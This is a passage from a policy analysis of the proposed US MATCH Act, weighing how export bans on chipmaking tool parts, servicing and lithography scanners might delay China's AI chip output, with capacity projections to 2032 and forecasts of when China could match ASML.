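The effect of a ban depends as much on how long replacements take to qualify as on how few companies supply the part. Banning a bracket made by only one foreign company would achieve little if a Chinese workshop could copy it in a month. RF power supplies and chucks are better targets because a toolmaker needs years of evidence that a replacement works reliably.

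Without Japan's help, the United States would have a harder time controlling chucks than RF generators. An RF generator needs chips to control its output, and the act's claim to authority over foreign products rests on such chips. A chuck is mostly ceramic and metal. If it has no American content, Washington would have to show that its maker used controlled US technology or equipment, which is difficult to prove about a factory in Japan. Tokyo therefore has more control than Washington over chucks, which members of Congress often give as their example of a chokepoint.

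### Foreign scanners without servicing

Cutting off servicing would affect machines China already owns. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron engineers are stationed full-time at Chinese fabs to calibrate tools and replace parts before they fail.

Estimates of how long the machines would last without this help vary a lot. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all the tools would be inoperable within a year. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the act, wrote that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete "within a few years". Neither estimate is accompanied by measurements of how scanners perform without servicing.

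The closest thing to a test is the withdrawal of American engineers after October 2022, which did not stop SMIC from expanding its 7nm production and raising its yields. That makes "within a year" implausible as a general rule for etchers and inspection tools. The evidence is weaker for scanners, because ASML has continued to service them, and SMIC could also get help from allied suppliers with its other machines.

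China would keep many of the people who service its chipmaking tools. ChinaTalk reports that most of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's field engineers in China are Chinese, and that some work for local subcontractors. If their employers left, fabs could hire them at a higher salary. The engineers would lose access to the manufacturer's specialists and software, so they would probably still handle routine jobs well but take much longer to fix unusual faults.

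A scanner's availability is the share of time it can work:

availability = hours between stops / (hours between stops + hours per stop)

| Hypothetical case | Hours between stops | Hours per stop | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ASML's help | 300 | 20 | 94% |
| Slower repairs | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Slower repairs and twice as many stops | 150 | 100 | 60% |

In the worst of these cases, the fab loses about a third of its scanner time, which is expensive but much less so than losing the scanners.

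Spare parts are a bigger problem. ChinaTalk gives the example of the laser, which an engineer has to replace when it wears out, and says it is unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver new ones. The House texts seem clearer, since they would restrict exports of all covered items to a listed fab, and the amended version names DUV light sources as a possible chokepoint. It is less clear whether officials would enforce the rule against Gigaphoton, which is Japanese. Beijing RSLaser might also be able to supply a replacement, though fitting its laser to an ASML scanner would take work.

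If no one in China can make a part, fabs could take apart some scanners to repair others. Suppose a country has 350 scanners, and each year 20% of them lose one such part. If every failure takes a machine out of use, about 180 remain after three years. If each scrapped machine provides parts for four others, five failures take only one scanner out of use, and about 310 remain. This works only if different parts fail in different machines, because scrapped machines can't supply a part that has worn out in all of them.

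Without servicing, scanners will probably lose accuracy before they stop working. If an ASML scanner's overlay error doubled from 2.5 nm to 5 nm, two masks for the same layer could be misaligned by 10 nm. Some cuts on a 7nm chip can tolerate only 7.5 nm, but many 28nm layers could tolerate 10 nm. A servicing ban might therefore lead fabs to move scanners from advanced chips to older ones, which is roughly what its supporters want. Fabs could respond by reserving their most accurate machines for the hardest layers.

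For AI chips, the first serious effect might come at the memory maker CXMT. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably China's scarcest input, and Tokyo Electron can still sell CXMT the etchers it needs to make HBM. The act would end those sales and also require a licence to service the machines CXMT already has. Losing new etchers would hurt CXMT more than it would hurt a company that was only trying to maintain its output, because CXMT is expanding fast.

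### Why the allies object

Supporters of the MATCH Act point to the gap between American and allied rules. McGuire argues that current controls are working, "but not well enough", because Chinese fabs can still get essential tools, components and servicing from the Netherlands and Japan. The House Select Committee on the CCP also wants controls on parts. FAI, which also supports the bill, adds in *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* that American companies already face restrictions on sales and servicing. When they leave, an allied competitor can take the business, so the United States loses revenue with little effect on China.

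The Dutch government called the act's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten promised to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in December (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position at a meeting on November 30 (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026, citing Politico). Germany has a direct interest because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML.

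The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls had no leakage. The first point is serious, since the act would work better with allied governments' help than against their opposition. But the second doesn't address McGuire's complaint, which is mainly about sales and servicing that Dutch and Japanese law allow.

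ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, nearly all of its business in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that JPMorgan expects a smaller loss of about 10% of ASML's revenue in 2028. China now accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue, so JPMorgan may be assuming that ASML will keep selling older machines there, or that it will depend less on China by 2028 anyway.

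ChinaTalk mentions that servicing tools in China brings in as much as 25% of a company's income. That can't be right for ASML, because its machine sales and servicing in China together make up only about 20% of its revenue. The 25% may refer to servicing worldwide. If servicing is also a quarter of ASML's business in China, losing it would cost the company about 5% of its revenue.

Strong demand elsewhere should reduce these losses for a while, because toolmakers had long order queues in 2026 and some machines meant for China could go to other customers. Lost servicing income is harder to replace, because it comes from machines already installed in China.

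Earlier American attempts to force allies to comply have gone badly. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is less likely to cause such a break, because negotiations have gone on for years and the act threatens certain companies' income, whereas Europe saw the pipeline as vital to its energy security. That seems right about the scale of the dispute, but the pipeline case also shows that an ally can order its companies to ignore American rules. If the Netherlands did so, ASML would have to break either Dutch or American law.

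### How might China retaliate?

Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). The most obvious way to retaliate would be to restrict rare-earth exports, a possibility ChinaTalk raises. This would affect toolmakers themselves, because the motors that move a scanner's stages use rare-earth magnets.

ChinaTalk suggests that China might hold back because the act comes from Congress. American negotiators could say they had no choice, as they did after Congress restricted trade with the Soviet Union in 1974. That excuse would be weaker here, because the president can veto the defence bill, and if he signs it, his officials will still decide who gets a servicing licence. Beijing would therefore have good reason to press the administration, and could use rare earths to do so.

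China could also punish the allies. If the Dutch government let the deadline pass, it could tell Beijing that Washington was to blame for the controls, instead of having to defend adopting them itself. Allied governments therefore have a reason not to cooperate even if they privately agree with the policy.

### Does cutting China off speed up substitution?

The argument that cutting off parts and servicing would speed China's substitution is sound but incomplete. Few toolmakers or fabs will risk a new Chinese part while a proven foreign one is available, and a ban removes that option.

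A cutoff can help a domestic supplier even while it hurts the industry it sells to. For example, Chinese toolmakers might build 1,000 etchers a year, 50 of them with domestic chucks. After a ban, they might be able to build only 300, all with domestic chucks. Etcher production would fall by 70%, but Chinese chuck makers would be learning from six times as many machines.

It is harder to show how much of China's progress the controls have caused. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market grew faster after the December 2024 listings than before, but subsidies and ordinary technical progress could also explain this.

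In 2025, Chinese companies gained ground in deposition and ion implantation tools, which the controls target, and lost it in packaging and testing tools, where US controls are looser. This fits the argument that controls speed up substitution. But lithography has faced the tightest controls for the longest time, and Chinese companies still sell hardly any of the world's lithography machines. The controls seem to speed up substitution mainly where Chinese companies already have a product that is nearly good enough.

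Defenders of the controls reply that China was going to replace foreign tools anyway. SMEE set out to build Chinese scanners in 2002, and the government-backed plan that CSIS quotes set targets for domestic lithography in 2015, well before the United States restricted the industry. YMTC's effort to replace American suppliers is weaker evidence because it began in 2019, three years before the October 2022 controls but in the same year that Washington got the Dutch to block EUV exports.

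The 2015 plan also shows the limits of this reply, because China missed its lithography targets by a wide margin. Fabs did not buy worse machines just because the government wanted self-sufficiency. CSET found that the controls later encouraged fabs to develop tools with domestic suppliers, which suggests that the controls changed fabs' behaviour more than they changed Beijing's goals. So China would probably have pursued self-sufficiency without the controls, but more slowly.

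Hengyunchang's falling orders in early 2025 suggest that the 2024 listings did not lead many toolmakers to switch to Chinese RF power supplies. A ban that all the allies joined would leave toolmakers with fewer foreign suppliers, so the MATCH Act would probably speed up the substitution of parts more than the listings did. For the same reason, it would also do more damage in the meantime.

Cutting off parts and servicing would give China little extra motivation to develop its own lithography tools, because it already has a state-backed immersion programme and a secret EUV project. A cutoff might still make fabs more willing to test Chinese scanners, since a fab that can't service its ASML machines has less to lose.

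A ban can speed up substitution and still hurt China overall. Suppose domestic chucks would take six years to replace foreign ones without a ban and three years with one. Without the ban, toolmakers build 1,000 etchers a year, or 6,000 in six years. With it, they build 300 a year for three years and then 1,000 a year, or 3,900 in total. The ban halves the time China needs to replace foreign chucks but leaves it with about a third fewer etchers after six years.

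By imposing the ban early, the United States and its allies lose the option of imposing it later. In the example without a ban, they could still threaten to cut off chucks in the fifth year, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan. With an early ban, that threat is worthless after the third year, and the foreign chuck makers have lost three more years of sales. The choice therefore depends on when slowing China matters most. Someone who expects the next few years to decide the competition in AI should prefer an early ban, while someone more worried about the 2030s has a reason to wait.

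Gradual, unilateral controls speed substitution without slowing China much, because Chinese companies know to look for other suppliers and have several years to buy from Japan and Europe. For a ban to work well, the allies would have to act together and with little notice, on parts that few companies make and that take years to qualify. The MATCH Act would align the allies more closely, but it would also give China at least five months' warning.

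## How long could export controls slow AI chip output under each answer?

Controls on ordinary tool parts could probably slow Chinese output of advanced chips for three to five years, and controls on immersion scanners for six to ten. The EUV ban should keep China from making the best chips for even longer. These periods overlap, so they can't be added together. A wider ban that began in 2027 would have most of its effect after 2030.

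### What would end each delay?

The dates below are rough estimates. All except the EUV dates assume that the United States and its allies stop selling to China in mid-2027, about when the MATCH Act's deadline would fall.

| Constraint | What controls can stop | What China needs | Likely date | Effect on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool parts | Sales of RF power supplies, chucks and other hard parts to toolmakers | Domestic parts proven on 7nm lines | 2029–2031 | Fewer |
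| Inspection | New tools, core parts, servicing | A bright-field inspector that fabs trust at 7nm | 2030–2032 | Fewer, through lower yield |
| Immersion lithography | New scanners, light sources, servicing | A scanner in volume use at 7nm | 2032–2036 | Fewer, once spare scanners run out |
| EUV | Complete machines, mirrors, drive lasers | A machine in volume use at 5nm and below | 2037–2042 | Weaker and more expensive |
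| Know-how and yield | Help from foreign engineers | High yields on large dies | No fixed date | Fewer and weaker |

Forecasters have mostly ignored ordinary parts, so the first date comes from simple arithmetic. If the hardest parts take about three years to qualify, and toolmakers start on replacements when a ban takes effect, the replacements will be ready around mid-2030. The date could be earlier because some toolmakers have already started, or later because some parts will fail their first tests. The nearest thing to a published schedule covers whole tools, not parts. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026) gives AMEC five to ten years to reach its 60% target for high-end tools, not the five that China Daily reported. However, AMEC has already shown equipment for logic chips at 5nm and below.

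There is no published forecast for inspection tools either. US rules already keep KLA's new tools and engineers out of the most advanced fabs, so a wider ban would mainly cut off suppliers in allied countries. Fabs would still make chips, but more of them would be faulty.

For immersion lithography, export controls can block ASML's machines and some of the parts for Chinese scanners. Some critical parts still come from Japan, but according to press reports collected on Slashdot, local suppliers caused the delays that held back output in 2026. If so, a Japanese ban on parts would add a second problem without affecting the one that limited production that year. Liu (2026), in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, reports that Chinese scanners don't threaten ASML's dominance unless Washington intervenes. A ban on ASML's machines would give those scanners their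 first large market.

Know-how is the hardest constraint for a government to control. In a 2021 CSET survey, seven industry experts rated skilled people as the most important input China lacked for making tools. According to the AI Futures Project, they gave skilled people about as much weight as the combination of investment, blueprints and foreign equipment to inspect. Export rules can stop a foreign engineer from servicing a Chinese fab, but they can't take back what SMIC's own engineers have learned. Privacy laws also limit how far ASML can track former employees, and it can rarely enforce their contracts in China.

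### Who forecasts what?

| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government plan, 2015 | Domestic machine before 2025 | Domestic machine before 2030 |
| Shenzhen EUV project, 2025 | | Working chips in 2028; insiders expect 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully domestic by 2030 | Pre-commercial by 2030 |
| Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, June 2026 | | High-volume machine unlikely within ten years |
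| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale 7nm use, 2032–2038 | Large-scale use at 5nm and below, 2037–2044 |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume manufacturing, 2028–2031 | No viable machine within ten years |

The forecasts differ less than they seem to, because Patel's and Ahn's views are both compatible with commercial use around 2040. Patel's "pre-commercial" EUV tool could be a very early machine, since ASML had tools that fitted that description from 2006 to 2019. Ahn, quoted by New Kerala, thinks China could manage a one-off demonstration.

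The AI Futures Project again bases its EUV dates on ASML's history. Twenty-three years passed between the founding of an American research consortium in 1997 and TSMC's 5nm production in 2020. Adding 23 years to China's 2015 plan gives 2038, and starting from 2021, when Huawei took a central role, gives 2044. The project also compares the Shenzhen prototype with the demonstration tools that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008, 12 to 14 years before 5nm production. That comparison gives 2037 to 2039.

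TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that UBS analysts instead used patents to assess China's progress in light sources and lasers. They judged China to be about as far along as ASML was 15 years before it mass-produced EUV tools. At ASML's pace, China would reach mass production in about 2041. Patents are a weak guide to whether a machine runs reliably, but the two methods give similar dates, which is some reason for confidence. However, both assume that China will repeat ASML's path at roughly ASML's speed.

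### Which forecasts have already failed?

The Chinese government has a poor record of meeting its targets for chipmaking tools. According to CSIS, its 2015 plan also called for Chinese companies to supply half the process equipment for 90–32nm chips before 2020 and 30% of it for 20–14nm chips before 2025. McGuire puts their share of the home market in 2023 at only 14% across all nodes, so they almost certainly missed the first target and probably missed the second. The immersion scanner due before 2025 reached fabs for testing in 2025 and went into production in 2026. To meet the 2030 target for EUV, China would have to finish far faster than it has on any lithography project so far.

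In 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions from the public, posed two questions precise enough to check. One asked whether a Chinese organization would make an immersion scanner capable of 140 wafers an hour before 2026. The answer appears to be no, because Yuliangsheng had only test machines by then and had not published their throughput. The other asks whether one will make an EUV machine capable of 90 wafers an hour before 2030. The 15 W light source that Langdao showed in October 2026 could probably support fewer than 23 wafers an hour.

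Announcements of breakthroughs have been even less useful. For example, a Chinese machine called Xizhi draws circuits with an electron beam instead of projecting them from a mask. CSIS points out that drawing point by point is far slower, so the machine suits research and mask-making but not volume production.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July 2024 that China was a decade behind the United States in chip technology, according to Fortune (2024). That December he said the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West (Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*). He gave the same range in a podcast interview reported in November 2026 by 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！* (2026). The December 2024 range should have fallen to 8 to 13 years by then if it were a countdown, so his estimates need careful reading.

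Fouquet was describing how far China trails competitors who are also improving, and that gap can stay the same size even if China improves quickly. McGuire turned the statement into a forecast when he told Congress that China would need 10 to 15 years to match ASML's most advanced machines. Only the forecast indicates when the delay might end. Fouquet also has a commercial interest in the gap seeming large, since that makes it easier to argue that selling China older machines is safe. The head of Zeiss, who put China about 15 years behind on EUV (Rahmoune, *Machine EUV*, 2026), also depends on ASML's sales.

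Pessimists about China have also made mistakes. McGuire testified in November 2025 that the sophistication of Chinese chipmaking had stalled, just as the first chips made on SMIC's denser N+3 process were about to go on sale.

### Three projections to 2032

A simple model gives a rough idea of what different controls would do to the number of chips. It follows Chinese capacity for 7nm-class wafers, in wafers a month at the end of each year:

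capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − share lost) + new capacity

It makes these assumptions:

- **Starting point.** China has 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. This is halfway between SemiAnalysis's forecast of 60,000 and the figure of under 20,000 in KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a report from early 2026.
- **Imports continue.** Fabs add 20,000 a year. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to add 15,000 in 2026.
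- **Imports stop.** Sales of foreign tools, and of parts for Chinese toolmakers, end in mid-2027. Fabs still add 20,000 that year with machines they have already received. They then add 5,000 a year until the end of 2030, using stored tools and the best Chinese ones. From 2031, Chinese etching, deposition and inspection tools are good enough for 7nm, and fabs add 15,000 a year.
- **Servicing also stops.** Fabs lose 15% of their existing capacity every year from 2028.
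- **Scanners.** These come from China's stockpile. The 45,000 wafers a month that fabs add between 2028 and 2032 would need roughly 14 to 23 scanners, and China may have 100 to spare.

| End of year | Imports continue | Imports stop, servicing continues | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 2027 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 2028 | 80,000 | 65,000 | 56,000 |
| 2029 | 100,000 | 70,000 | 53,000 |
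| 2030 | 120,000 | 75,000 | 50,000 |
| 2031 | 140,000 | 90,000 | 57,000 |
| 2032 | 160,000 | 105,000 | 64,000 |

With imports and servicing, China passes 64,000 wafers a month in early 2028 and 105,000 in early 2030. Stopping imports alone would delay reaching 105,000 by nearly three years, and stopping both would delay reaching 64,000 by nearly five.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the result for the end of 2032.

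| Changed assumption | Imports continue | Imports stop, servicing continues | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 20,000 or 60,000 | 140,000–180,000 | 85,000–125,000 | 55,000–73,000 |
| Expand at half or double the pace | 100,000–280,000 | 73,000–170,000 | 41,000–110,000 |
| Chinese tools ready after 2032, or by the end of 2028 | 160,000 | 85,000–125,000 | 45,000–77,000 |
| Lose 30% or 5% a year without servicing | 160,000 | 105,000 | 41,000–89,000 |

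The estimated loss of output depends most on how fast China would have expanded without an import ban. In 2032, a ban removes about 28,000 wafers a month if China would have grown slowly anyway, and 110,000 if it would have grown at twice the assumed pace. The length of the delay depends more on other assumptions. Without servicing, it ranges from about three and a half years if fabs lose 5% a year to six years if they lose 30%. The delay would be longer if the scanners could not run at all without ASML, which McGuire thinks is likely.

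Either pace is possible. TrendForce reported that China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 19% to 14% between the first and second quarters of 2026, so imports may already be slowing. But KrASIA's sources said China wanted to reach 100,000 advanced wafers, presumably a month, within one to two years, which implies adding at least 40,000 a year. One source mentioned a target of 500,000 more by 2030, which would need about seven times the pace assumed here.

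The AI chip estimates assume that Huawei gets a third of the wafers, 35% of its dies work and 80% of its packages survive assembly. At those yields, each wafer gives about 20 chips the size of the Ascend 950. At the end of 2032, Huawei could be making 12.8 million chips a year with imports, 8.4 million without imports, and 5.1 million without imports or servicing. All three figures are far above its estimated 1.5 million in 2026 because they assume that China has solved its shortage of high-bandwidth memory. They also assume constant yield. Raising the die yield from 35% to 53% would offset the entire loss from the import ban.

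### Why the delays do not add up

Chinese companies are working on parts, inspection tools and scanners at the same time, so a complete Chinese production line can't be finished until the slowest of these is ready. If that is the scanner, controls that delay parts by two years would reduce the number of tools in the meantime but may not delay the complete line.

Some of the work must be done in sequence, however. A scanner maker needs a working 7nm line to test its machine on, and the AI Futures Project notes that controls on deposition, etching and metrology tools could limit such testing. Suppose the other tools are ready in 2030, the scanner hardware is ready in 2031, and the scanner then needs two years of adjustment on real wafers. The line would be finished in 2033. If controls delayed the other tools by two years, to 2032, the adjustment couldn't start until then, and the line would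 be finished in 2034, a year later.

Uncertainty gives controls on several inputs another advantage. If parts, inspection tools and scanners each have an even chance of being ready by 2032, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three are ready by then is only one in eight. A government that doesn't know which project will be last may therefore want to restrict all of them. But the chances are not independent, because all three projects rely on the same state funds, fabs and engineers. The AI Futures Project lists how far China can do this work in parallel as a question it could not answer.

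Removing one constraint also makes the next one matter more. Memory probably limits Huawei's output now. If HBM became plentiful, SMIC's 7nm capacity would become a bigger problem, and Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, already consider it more immediate than chip design. Pan and Baptista (2026), in *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*, report that SMIC itself doesn't expect supply to ease soon.

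If fabs then expanded as fast as the official targets require, scanners could become scarce again. An extra 500,000 wafers a month would need at least 150 immersion scanners, more than China seems to have spare. If China built its own scanners, Samirul Ariff Othman told Lee, the challenge would shift to making them reliably, improving them continuously and getting competitive yields. EUV would also need a photoresist that Chinese companies have barely begun to research.

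Production volume may be the last constraint China overcomes. 凤凰网 reports that ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025 and expected to deliver about 65 in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027. A Chinese company that built its first five commercial machines in 2038 would need decades at that rate to match those three years of deliveries. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) cites a forecast that China will be 66% self-sufficient at advanced nodes by 2035, which would leave about a third of its needs unmet.

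### Could AI shorten these times?

ASML developed EUV without modern AI, so forecasts based on its history don't account for any speedup from AI. The AI Futures Project thinks that speedup could be considerable. Coding agents can already work on the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, and on the software that corrects mask patterns and interprets measurements. Better simulations could replace some physical experiments, automated laboratories could run the rest faster, and AIs working as researchers could learn more from each one. But the project doesn't estimate the time saved, and calls the size of the effect a large source of uncertainty.

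A standard formula shows what the answer depends on:

time with AI = time without AI × (1 − s + s/k)

Here s is the share of the work that AI can speed up, and k is how many times faster that work becomes. A ten-year project would take seven years if AI made 40% of the work four times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would only cut it to six, because the other 60% would still take as long. If AI made 70% of the work four times as fast, the project would take less than five years. Simulations and automated laboratories could therefore matter more than better coding agents, because they would raise s.

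AI would probably help more with some constraints than others. Inspection should benefit most, since sorting real defects from harmless variation is largely a software problem. Parts makers still have to run their products for thousands of hours to show that they last, and Zeiss's mirrors take months to make. Developing an EUV machine involves both work that AI can speed up and slow physical work like this. ASML can use AI too, so the gap in chip quality might not narrow even if China reached each milestone sooner. Reaching them sooner would still increase the number of chips China makes, because its output of 7nm chips doesn't depend on how good ASML's newest machine is.

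### A delay of three years or ten

Advocates of controls seldom say how long the delay has to last. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, a goal with no end date. McGuire looks mainly at the near future, and calculates from the companies' published plans that Huawei's best AI chip will be 4% as powerful as Nvidia's best by the end of 2027.

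A wider ban on tools would come rather late if the next three years decide who leads in AI. In the projection, stopping imports reduces China's total output of 7nm-class wafers by 14% in 2027–2029 and by 35% in 2030–2032. Stopping servicing as well increases those reductions to 23% and 58%. The effect builds slowly because fabs would have received many of their machines before the ban, and existing lines would keep running. On a short timeline, HBM and finished AI chips are therefore a greater concern, because a leak or a new restriction there changes output within months.

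The longer the timeline, the more tools matter, especially lithography. The existing EUV ban needs only continued Dutch cooperation and probably affects chip quality until the late 2030s. A servicing ban has a large effect on the number of chips made in the early 2030s, but it also encourages fabs to give Chinese toolmakers the practice they need. Fouquet argues in the 凤凰网 report that it is better to stay several generations ahead of China than to cut it off, and says the DUV machines ASML sells there use a platform from 2015. His company profits from those sales, but his argument is somewhat persuasive for anyone who cares mainly about the late 2030s. It is much weaker for 2031, when most Chinese 7nm capacity will still depend on foreign scanners.

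A ten-year policy also has to remain in force that long. If the final MATCH Act kept the five-year limit in the House versions, it would lapse around the end of 2031. By then, Chinese parts and inspection tools may be nearly good enough for 7nm, but Chinese scanners probably will not be.
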